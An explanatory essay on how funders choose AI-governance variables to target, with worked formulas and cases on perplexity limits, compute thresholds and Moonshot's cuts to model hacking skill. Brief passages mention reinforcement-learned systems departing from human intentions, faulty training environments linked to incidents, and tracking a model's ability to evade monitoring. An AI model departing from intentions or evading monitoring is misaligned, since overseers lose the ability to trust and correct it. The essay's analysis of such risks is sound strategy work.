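# Choosing which variables of AI development to try to influence

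## What the three criteria say and where they come from

People who want the development of advanced AI to go well have to choose which feature of the world to try to change, such as the year in which very capable systems arrive or the number of companies that compete to build them. Suppose a charitable funder has ten million dollars, enough for only one of three proposals. A campaign group wants to lobby for a law that would delay the most powerful AI systems. A team of security engineers wants to protect those systems against theft. A policy institute wants to brief legislators, most of whom know little about the subject.

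The proposals are hard to compare because they produce different things: months of delay, prevented thefts, and legislators who understand what they are voting on. Each proposal is worth funding only to the extent that it makes a good final result more likely. That depends on whether the funder can significantly change the variable the proposal targets, whether that variable significantly affects the final result, and whether the funder knows which direction of change is good.

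### The terms

A *variable* is a feature of the world that can take different values and may affect how AI turns out. The funder's options concern three variables: when powerful AI arrives, how hard the systems are to steal, and how well legislators understand AI. An *intervention* is an action, such as a law, a grant or a campaign, meant to change one or more variables.

An *intermediate goal* is a change in a variable that someone seeks because it makes a good final outcome more likely. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a questionnaire that the think tank Rethink Priorities sent to specialists in late 2022, describes such a goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The survey's example from global health is a better or cheaper malaria vaccine, which is narrower than saving lives and broader than a grant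 to one laboratory. In *Framing AI strategy*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman (2023) warned that the word "goal" sounds like something one either reaches or misses, such as the creation of a treaty. Many intermediate goals, such as gaining influence, are matters of degree, and it is usually better to treat them that way.

A *good outcome* is a long-run result of AI development that the person choosing counts as good. The funder here wants only to avoid catastrophe. Someone with a more ambitious goal may find it harder to direct their work. *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, part of a debate among effective altruists, argues that work against existential risk can have clear points of leverage, but that there is no single "control knob" for how good the long-term future is.

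The *baseline* is the value a variable would have if the funder did nothing, which is often different from today's value. If AI companies are going to tighten their security anyway, because theft would cost them money, then a security grant buys only the improvement beyond that. The baseline for one variable can also depend on the value of another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* suggests that if powerful AI is a long way off, or arrives gradually, other people may put very large amounts of money and skilled time into safety, comparable to the attention climate change gets. A funder who expects that world should expect a high baseline for safety research and a modest contribution of their own.

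*Sensitivity* is how much the chance of a good outcome changes when a variable changes by one unit, for example in percentage points per year of delay. Its *sign* is positive if raising the variable makes a good outcome more likely and negative if it makes one less likely.

Sensitivity can vary between situations. Stein-Perlman models this by assuming that each unit of useful work adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the chance of success is *p*, a unit of work then raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 0.5, so work at any other *p* is 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as effective as it is there. That is 0.36 times as effective at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.04 times at *p* = 0.99. The funder therefore does the most good in a world where success and failure are about equally likely. Stein-Perlman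 also notes that someone who cannot tell whether their world is 1% doomed or 99% doomed may put the overall chance of success near one half, but their work is still as ineffective as it would be in either world.

Five terms belong to AI itself.

- A *timeline* is the time left until AI of a stated level of capability exists. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, who asked readers of the forum LessWrong which variables matter most, gave an informal version: "When will crazy AI stuff start to happen?"
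- *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff leaves people little time to notice a mistake and correct it.
- *Alignment* is making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns very capable systems that pursue something else.
- A *frontier developer* is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.
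- *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it without paying to train it, which is why the security engineers in the example would start there.

### The criteria, and a target that fails each

A variable is a promising target if it meets three conditions:

1. The person choosing can move it significantly from its baseline.
2. The chance of a good outcome depends on it significantly.
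3. The person choosing knows which direction is good.

A variable can do well on sensitivity and sign and still be too hard to influence. Steven Byrnes, in reply to Kokotajlo and Nabeshima, proposed one such variable: how far powerful AI will depend on unusual hardware. At one end of the range, the software runs well on chips that anyone can buy. At the other, it needs an exotic machine that only one company knows how to build. In that case governments would have a better chance of controlling who runs it, at least for the couple of years before somebody reinvented or stole the technology, though Byrnes thought even this fairly far-fetched. If the effect is real and large, dependence on rare hardware would be good news for a funder who wants to avoid catastrophe. But the degree of dependence is determined mostly by how the algorithms turn out to work, which a grant will hardly change. The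 variable may be worth forecasting, then, but it is a poor thing to spend money on. Kokotajlo called it interesting but too predictable, and was willing to bet that custom hardware would give a speedup of less than ten times over what other major AI companies use.

Low sensitivity is easier to overlook, because the work can fully succeed and still achieve very little. Suppose the security engineers offer to protect the weights of a model several generations old, when anyone can download equally capable models for free. They can make the old weights harder to steal, and nobody who fears catastrophe would want them easier to steal, but a thief would gain no capability that the public lacks. The same work on a frontier developer's newest model might score differently, so "security" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

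The number of organisations that control the most powerful AI illustrates the remaining kind of failure, in which it is unclear which direction of change would be better. The number can change, because governments can approve or block mergers and developers can choose to merge. It probably also matters a great deal. Stein-Perlman quotes the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who suggests that fewer rivals might help because a company that made deals with its competitors, or merged with them, could put alignment first with less fear that an incautious competitor would overtake it. On the other hand, if one organisation alone held such systems, no rival could check it if its leaders or its systems went wrong. A funder able to halve the number of developers would have to settle that argument before knowing whether to do so.

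### Why a target needs all three

A rough formula makes the dependence plain. Let an intervention move a variable by *d* units from its baseline, let each unit change the chance of a good outcome by *s* percentage points, and let *q* be the probability that the funder has the direction right. If a mistake about direction produces an equally large effect the other way, the expected gain is

*d* × *s* × (2*q* − 1).

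Suppose the intervention moves the variable by two units and each unit is worth one percentage point. With 90% confidence about direction, the expected gain is 1.6 points. With 50% confidence it is zero, however large *d* and *s* are. At 40%, the expected loss is 0.4 points, and the funder would do better to push the other way or keep the money. Because the terms multiply, high scores on two of them cannot make up for a zero on the third.

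Trying to influence a variable that will not move, or that hardly matters, wastes the grant. Pushing a variable in the wrong direction does harm, and *d* and *s*, the qualities that made the target attractive, then multiply that harm. This is a reason to check the direction of the most powerful interventions most carefully.

The formula treats an intervention as changing only one variable, but a law that delays AI might also change which companies lead and how much they trust the government. Even the effect on one variable may depend on timing. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a pause that begins and ends before the critical period of AI development may not add to the time available during that period, and may even shorten it. The campaign group's delay could therefore increase or reduce that time.

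### Where the ideas come from

No one appears to have proposed the three criteria as a set. They come from about a decade of writing on what Stein-Perlman calls strategy, meaning research that informs interventions towards a particular goal.

Two of the three criteria already appear in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more intelligent than people. Because the future of AI is so uncertain, Bostrom recommends work that is robustly positive and elastic to effort. *Superintelligence 29*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, explains "robustly positive" as good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and "elastic" as giving a high output for each unit of input. Requiring robustness is a strict way of requiring that the sign be known, though some members of the reading group doubted that robustness should count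 for anything beyond expected value. Elasticity is close to movability. Bostrom doesn't name sensitivity separately, so readers have to treat it as part of the value of the output.

Bostrom was judging projects, and he favoured strategic analysis and capacity building over attempts to push a variable such as the arrival date of AI. This meant learning more, and assembling capable people and donors who could act on what they learned. He thought there may be undiscovered "crucial considerations", ideas that could substantially change one's views, for instance by showing that an important intervention thought to be helpful is harmful, or the reverse. If so, it makes sense to look for them before pushing hard on anything. He also thought timing mattered, because a discovery makes information available sooner than it would otherwise have been. For many questions in mathematics or philosophy, an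 earlier answer is worth little, but an answer about AI safety is worth much more before powerful AI exists than after.

Early effects of AI could also change a judgement about whether increasing a variable is good or bad. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* lists changes AI might bring, including far more centralised control of militaries, cheap offensive equipment such as drones, and wider participation in democracy. Even a change that matters less on its own could, if it came early, affect who holds power when later changes arrive. For example, whether it is good to strengthen a government's control over AI may depend on how AI has already changed that government.

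The January 2021 poll by Kokotajlo and Nabeshima shows the shift from projects to variables. They began with five examples, including timelines, takeoff speed and whether one organisation or many would control the most powerful systems, and invited readers to add others and vote on them. Readers were to judge each variable by its importance for predicting and influencing how AI goes. This combines two uses in one score, although Byrnes's hardware question shows that a variable can matter more for one than for the other. The organisers recognised that importance alone was too loose a standard. Their example was the alignment of AI systems in the distant future. This matters, but they saw little use in considering it and did not want readers to rate it highly. It is so close to the final outcome that naming it does not help a funder decide what to do.

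In the same year Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in a passage Stein-Perlman quotes that the field lacked the strategic clarity and forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals gave a high return, or were even "net-positive to pursue". A high return requires both movability and sensitivity, and whether a goal is net-positive depends on its sign. He added that with clearer goals, the foundation could have funded more people who were pursuing them effectively, including people who did not share its concern for the very long-term future. The survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities was one response. It asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 replied.

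Stein-Perlman's essay lists intermediate goals as one of ten ways of framing AI strategy. On this account, they are needed because "make AI go better" is too vague to act on. Using the neighbouring frames, a researcher might find candidate goals by tracing how a particular catastrophe would happen and asking what would be enough to prevent it, or by starting from a future that went well and asking which conditions made the difference. One of the essay's examples is that a race between AI companies may be less natural than people commonly assume. If winning would be bad even for the winner, a company that understood the danger would have no reason to race. How well companies understand the risk, as distinct from how fast they are going, might then be an attractive variable to target.

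The essay also pairs some of the criteria in passing. It suggests choosing which decisions to influence because they are important and seem tractable to influence, two criteria also used in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework for comparing causes. For spreading ideas, it looks for ones that are tractable to spread and would improve decisions if people accepted them. This pairs movability with a good effect, but mostly leaves the sign of the effect implicit in the word "improve".

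Later work has separated the variables from the means of changing them. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, distinguishes research that maps the "strategic parameters" of AI development from research on the key actors and the levers they hold, and puts work that sets priorities in a third category. A funder needs all three to know which parameters anyone can change and in which direction to change them. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* holds that AI governance still lacks the clarity to choose between such options, because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. It proposes evaluating strategies against several possible futures, while also trying to forecast the most likely one.

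## Defining a variable precisely enough to judge it

The campaign group that wants to delay powerful AI cannot score its proposal on the three criteria until it says what it would delay. A ban on new data centres, a waiting period before each release and a rule that holds back one leading company would all pass as "slowing AI" in conversation, yet one might help while another did harm. A funder can get from a loose phrase like this to something worth scoring in five steps:

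1. List candidate variables, including ones that nobody has yet asked for money to change.
2. Split any candidate that bundles together things that can move separately.
3. State a unit for each variable, and the range of values that someone could realistically bring about.
4. Draw which variables affect which others, and how they affect the final outcome.
5. Choose a measure, which is something observable that stands in for the variable.

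In practice people go back and forth between the steps. They often discover that they still have a bundle when they try to choose a measure.

### What "slowing AI" contains

In 2023 Stein-Perlman listed 22 variables related to slowing AI. A few describe the speed of progress itself. Others are things that extra time might provide, such as more safety research or a larger community of specialists. Still others are side effects, such as more years in which people could misuse AI or great powers could go to war before powerful AI could help prevent either. Whether slowing AI is good overall depends on all of these. The list is useful even to someone with no opinion on that, because it shows that "slowing AI" covers separate questions about when to slow, whom to slow and which systems to slow.

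*When* progress slows matters because an extra month is probably worth more late than early. Near the end, researchers can study models that are almost dangerous, and governments have a clearer idea of what they face. Some interventions gain early time at the expense of late time. In Stein-Perlman's example, a developer would multiply its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) by ten every year, but a policy allows it only to double. After two years it has 4 times its original compute instead of 100 times. If the policy then ends, and the developer can get the chips, its compute will grow much faster than tenfold a year until it has made up most of the gap. The policy will have slowed AI when that mattered least and sped it up later. Persuading developers to publish less of their research, by contrast, would slow progress both now and later.

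It matters whom an intervention slows, because few interventions slow everyone equally. American export controls slow Chinese developers, and American domestic regulation slows American ones. A voluntary pause slows the developers conscientious enough to join. Slowing only the leader brings its rivals closer, which increases the number of companies near the frontier.

It matters *which systems* are slowed, because most AI carries little risk of catastrophe. A tax on all computing, for example, would also slow weather forecasting. Stein-Perlman suggests that the real aim is to slow the risky kinds of AI, which might mean large language models, agents trained by trial and error, or any model that shows alarming abilities in evaluations.

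The campaign group could therefore say that it wants every developer in the United States and China to delay training general-purpose agents for six months, starting when such agents can do most AI research unaided. People could still object, for instance, that China will not agree, but they would all be judging the same proposal.

Splitting variables makes them harder to analyse together, because the combinations multiply. Convergence Analysis describes a paper by Hua and Belfield on European competition law that used four variables with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 possible worlds. Hua and Belfield dropped most of the combinations and considered the variables separately. Another study it reviews, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations, and the team needed a computer to find four representative ones. It is sensible to stop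 splitting when a further split would no longer change anyone's view of the direction, the size of the effect or who could bring it about.

### Splitting "government involvement in AI"

Stein-Perlman calls government involvement multidimensional, but people often argue about it as a single variable. "More government involvement" covers subsidies for data centres, military purchases, safety tests, export controls and nationalisation. Several of these would speed AI up and others would slow it down, so whether someone thinks more involvement is good depends mostly on which of them they have in mind.

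The government's role can first be split into paying customer and regulator. Regulation still covers several different things, including licences before training, tests before release, liability after an accident and duties to report incidents. Even "more testing before release" could mean that evaluators test more models, have longer with each one, or have the power to block a release. The share of frontier models that independent evaluators test before release is a single quantity, from 0 to 100%, that a legislator could raise.

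There is now a direction to argue about. Testing may reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still fix it. On the other side, a hurried test may reassure people falsely, and a test before public release comes too late if the danger lies in how the company uses the model internally. Neither argument applies to military purchases, which is a sign that the split was worth making. Other parts of the bundle come out differently:

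| Part of "government involvement" | Possible unit | Argument for raising it | Argument against raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | Share of frontier models tested | Finds dangers while the developer can still fix them | A weak test gives false reassurance |
| Public money for building frontier AI | Dollars a year | Gives elected officials a say in how developers use the technology | Brings powerful AI sooner and encourages other states to compete |
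| Officials' attention to AI | Hours of briefing for each legislator | Leads to better decisions in an emergency | May convince officials that AI is powerful without convincing them that it is dangerous |
| Ability to halt a training run | Hours from order to shutdown, where fewer is better | Stops a dangerous project in time | Gives a government a weapon against companies it dislikes |

The objection to briefings comes from Stein-Perlman, who points out that "AI is really powerful" is easier to grasp than the case for danger and is a necessary part of that case. The policy institute in the funder's example would have to take this seriously, and might replace "hours of briefing" with the share of legislators who can explain how a developer might lose control of a system. That share is harder to raise, but it is clearer whether raising it would help or harm.

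### Units and feasible ranges

Sensitivity is an effect per unit, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses the unit. That choice can matter more than it seems to. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima's poll defined a timeline informally and also gave two more exact definitions: the date of the first AI able to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and the date of the first potential point of no return that AI brings about. A law that restricts how companies use AI, but not how they build it, might postpone the point of no return without delaying the capable system. Several of the poll's other definitions include the phrase "in the critical period", so a high level of concern about AI in 2021 would not count towards its "risk awareness" variable if the concern had faded by the time it was needed.

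Some variables have no natural unit. For example, the kind of AI that first becomes very powerful could be any of several types, so sensitivity here means how much difference it would make to switch from one type to another.

A variable's feasible range covers the changes that the person choosing could bring about, which are usually a small part of the changes one can imagine. The arrival date of powerful AI might vary by decades across possible futures, but a ten-million-dollar campaign might at best change it by a few weeks. Dividing the benefit of a ten-year delay by 520 will not give the benefit of a one-week delay, because the first week may go unused and some research projects need a year to produce anything. The funder should instead estimate the effect of changes within the feasible range.

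Ranges also depend on who is choosing. As Convergence Analysis puts it, a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another. A small charity has to take the number of frontier developers as given, whereas a competition regulator can block a merger.

### Causal level and double counting

Suppose the policy institute's theory is that briefings improve legislators' understanding, better understanding leads them to pass a testing law, the law makes developers test more thoroughly, and thorough testing prevents a catastrophe. The funder could target any link in this chain. "Catastrophic models that testers catch" is close to the final outcome, and nobody doubts that more is better, but no grant acts on it directly. "Briefings held" is close to the funder's action. The institute can double the number of briefings by next spring, but this may not affect the risk of catastrophe, or may increase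 it.

The formula in the previous section shows how fast confidence about direction decays along a chain. Suppose the funder is 90% sure of the sign of each link, errors at different links are independent, and a link with the wrong sign is as strong as one with the right sign. Two wrong signs cancel, so the probability that a chain of *n* links has the expected sign overall is

(1 + (2*q* − 1)<sup>*n*</sup>) / 2.

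With *q* = 0.9, this is 90% for one link and about 70% for four. The factor that multiplies the expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.41.

A variable in the middle of the chain is often best, because people with different expertise can judge the links on either side of it. People who know legislatures can judge whether the briefings will produce a testing law, and people who know AI can judge whether the law would prevent anything, but few people can judge both. Choosing a variable nearer the end makes it easier to tell whether changing it would be good but harder to tell whether we can change it, because the money still has to work through the same uncertain links.

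Drawing the chain also prevents double counting. Stein-Perlman's list includes both slower progress and more safety research, but slower progress is desirable partly because it allows more research. If a year's delay adds three percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, two of them through the extra research, a funder who credits the delay with three points and then adds two for the research counts those two points twice. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the variables overlap and suggested that the list should perhaps be a tree or a graph. Stein-Perlman also left out the quality of AI regulation because more basic variables can account for it.

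Clarke and colleagues built such a graph, with 26 variables that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe directly or through one another. Convergence Analysis likes that one can enter a strategy as a change to a particular variable and follow the effect, but considers the method fragile because much has to be right from the start and the real dynamics are complex and unprecedented. A funder with three proposals can find most of the double counting with a one-page sketch, but it is wise not to rely on the numbers for much more than that.

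### Variables to forecast and variables to influence

Kokotajlo and Nabeshima's poll used a single vote to cover both forecasting and influencing a variable. Readers disagreed sharply over one entry, whether one organisation or many will control powerful AI, which went from downvoted to strongly upvoted. The poll also included the "alignment tax", the extra difficulty of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Someone who plans to get developers to accept that extra difficulty has to know how many must agree, while someone who plans to reduce it through research can do the same work however many organisations there are. On this reading, how important it is to forecast a variable depends on what one is deciding.

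The difficulty of alignment is the clearest case of a variable that people may be unable to change but that still determines what they should do. How hard it is to make a very capable system pursue what people intend may be a fixed fact about such systems. Research changes how much people know and how good their methods are, which are separate variables from the difficulty itself. Convergence Analysis summarises how Anthropic has planned for uncertainty about that difficulty. If alignment is fairly easy, better safety techniques help developers train beneficial systems. In the pessimistic case, the techniques fail, and the most valuable product of the research is evidence that persuades others the problem is insoluble.

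Forecasting a variable can be valuable even if nobody can influence it. Suppose a grant for safety techniques adds three percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment is moderately hard and nothing if it is extremely hard. A grant for the ability to stop AI development adds one point in the first case and two in the second. If the cases are equally likely, each grant has an expected value of 1.5 points. A funder who could find out which case was true would choose the better grant each time and expect 2.5 points, a gain of one point from the information alone. Variables like the difficulty of alignment therefore belong on the list, marked as things to learn about.

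### A measure that comes apart from its variable: perplexity

In late 2026, two frontier developers disagreed publicly about the last step, choosing a measure. The variable was how capable AI systems are relative to people's ability to control them. The proposed measure was perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. To calculate it, researchers take *N* tokens of text that the model has not seen and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over the *N*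 tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the variable to track is the quality of the predictor. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president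 Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

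The measure is attractive because it is a number, unlike "safe enough", and because it has remained informative while newer models have made many benchmarks obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It can also warn of a change of pace. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

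In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, the most basic being that it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's loss scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have permitted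 nearly all of the company's progress in that time, including models that reason at length before answering.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers an estimate of how much progress such a limit would miss today. It fits a line to 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, predicting each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. The reduction might be smaller, because the data come from a period without a limit, and developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

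Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the perplexity score but barely weaken the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but changes to how the model divides text into tokens, or to what it is trained to predict, are harder to classify as cheating because a company might have honest reasons for them.

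The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could hold down the measured number while making alignment worse.

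These objections are strong against perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki did not propose that. Kaplan would keep the perplexity limit and also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and could use them all at once when it ended. They still think the limit would be better than none, provided a reasonable third party acted as judge, since companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. That seems right if the first version really is open to amendment, though a company that has arranged its research around a loophole will have a reason to defend it.

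On a composite index of capability, as on an IQ test, the size of a point depends on how the designers built the scale. The 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 may not represent the same gain as 12 points higher up the scale, so "one point lower" is a poor unit for measuring sensitivity.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Legislators had already chosen a different measure, the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

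Compute has advantages over perplexity. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when a regulator could still intervene, and an inspector can compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity use. California's way of counting also includes the stage of training that perplexity leaves out. But a fixed compute threshold lets through more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model just under the threshold can do what took eight times as much compute three years earlier. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz preferred perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

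According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, often far less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. Unless California's counting rules give much larger totals than McCandlish's, some of the world's most capable models already fall below the state's threshold for a frontier model. Europe's lower threshold will cover more of them, along with many weaker models.

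Both laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and neither forbids anyone to exceed the threshold. Setting the threshold badly is therefore less harmful than it would be under OpenAI's proposal. A threshold that is too low creates paperwork for harmless models. If it is too high, the law misses a dangerous model, though a regulator might still arrange scrutiny by other means. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

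## Testing whether we can move the variable

Once a variable has a unit and a measure, the funder can estimate how far a given effort would move it. The quantity to estimate is the change from the baseline, divided by what we spend. In symbols, the expected change per unit of effort is

*p* × (*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − *r*) × *t* / *E*.

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline and *v*<sub>1</sub> is the value if the push succeeds. The effort *E* raises the probability of success by *p*. Other people's adjustments undo a fraction *r* of the change, and what remains lasts for a fraction *t* of the period that matters.

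### An estimate from start to finish

Suppose the policy institute wants ten million dollars to campaign for a law requiring independent tests before release. The variable is the share of frontier models that independent evaluators test over the next four years. The figures that follow are invented, but they are the kind a funder could ask for.

The value of *p* depends mostly on who "we" are. Stein-Perlman lists what states and AI companies can do. A state can regulate, nationalise a company or sign a treaty, and a company can merge with a rival or publish less of its research. A charitable funder or a researcher can do none of this and has to persuade somebody who can. *Advanced AI governance* treats each actor's powers separately from the ways of influencing that actor, and an estimate should too. For a legislature with the votes to pass the law, *p* is close to 1. If the institute's campaign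 would raise the law's chances from 20% to 25%, *p* is 0.05 for the funder.

Evaluators test 40% of frontier models today, but developers are expanding testing voluntarily, and the baseline, which is the average over the four years without a law, would be 60%. The law would raise that average to 85%. If the push succeeds, it therefore adds 25 points, even though 85% is 45 points above today's level.

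Opponents reduce *p*. If a trade association would respond to the campaign with one of its own, the rise from 20% to 25% must already account for the effect of that response.

People who don't oppose the law may still adjust to it in ways that undo part of the change. A company might describe a new model as an update to one that evaluators have already tested. Economists call a similar pattern a rebound effect. People who buy more efficient cars drive further, so they save less fuel than the engineers calculated. Suppose such adjustments undo a fifth of the gain, so that *r* is 0.2. If *r* were above 1, the push would move the variable in the wrong direction.

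Finally, the law takes a year to come into force, and two years later a weaker federal law replaces it. The original law operates for two years out of four, so *t* is 0.5.

The expected change is 0.05 × 25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or half a percentage point for ten million dollars. More exactly, the funder is buying a 5% chance of a ten-point change. Someone who assumed the law would pass and compared its 85% with today's 40% would have promised 45 points, ninety times as much. Most of the difference comes from *p*, which advocates tend to leave out because they are describing what the law would do.

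### Moonshot's cuts to hacking skill

People rarely measure both a push and its baseline, but the Chinese developer Moonshot did so in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

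Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

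Measured against the right baseline, the cuts lowered hacking skill by 9.5 points, but the trend raised it by 57 points, six times as much. Hacking skill therefore rose by almost 48 points between the two released models, and comparing only those models could wrongly suggest that the cuts had failed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's general gains to much more computation in the later stages of training.

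We can also express the effect of the cuts as a delay. Testers already had K3 on 23 July, when the American standards agency NIST published its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and K3.1 Pro followed three months later. If skill rose evenly over those months, the cuts delayed it by about two weeks.

Percentage points are misleading here because scores cannot go above 100% and the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which sounds much more impressive than a drop in its score from 90.5% to 81%. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success rose about nineteenfold between K3 and the uncut version, and the cuts then divided them by a little over two. The trend is still much larger than the effect of the cuts, but the cuts look more effective than they do in percentage points.

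A change is easier to judge against the feasible range. Moonshot could have kept its freely available models at 33.3% by publishing nothing newer than K3, so it had a range of 57 points and used about a sixth of it.

The range is different if the variable is the hacking skill of the best model that anyone can download. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. An attacker free to choose among all open models would have had one that scored 90.5% without the cuts and still has one that scores 85.7%. The change is now under five points, about half of what Moonshot achieved on its own model, and Moonshot could not have increased it even by publishing nothing. It used the whole of its range, but the range was tiny. Any further reduction would have needed DeepSeek's cooperation. (A difference of a few points may also be noise, and the test is Moonshot's own, so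 outsiders cannot check it.)

It is hard to say how long the effect will last. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skill back in. Another open model will also probably soon reach the level of skill that Moonshot held back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models behind the leading closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

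### Pulling the rope sideways

A funder with limited money might look for variables that nobody else is trying to move. Robin Hanson, an economist, made the classic argument for this in *Policy Tug-O-War*. Public policy can vary in thousands of ways, but most political argument concerns a few of them, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He pictures each of these disputes as a rope with a crowd at either end. One more person pulling at an end hardly moves the rope, and has little reason to think they know better than the crowd which way it should go. Hanson advises pulling the rope sideways, for instance by changing what the government taxes while leaving the overall rate alone. Few people will resist such changes,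 and since few have thought about them, there are probably good ones left to find.

A simple model shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose two sides spend money to push a variable in opposite directions, and its position in its range equals the first side's share of the total. If each side spends 100 million dollars, the variable sits at 50%, and another ten million from the first side moves it to 110/210, or 52.4%. If each side spends only five million, the same extra ten million moves it to 15/20, or 75%, which is more than ten times as far. The less contested variable is therefore the better target unless moving it a given distance affects the final outcome less than about a tenth as much as moving the more contested one the same distance.

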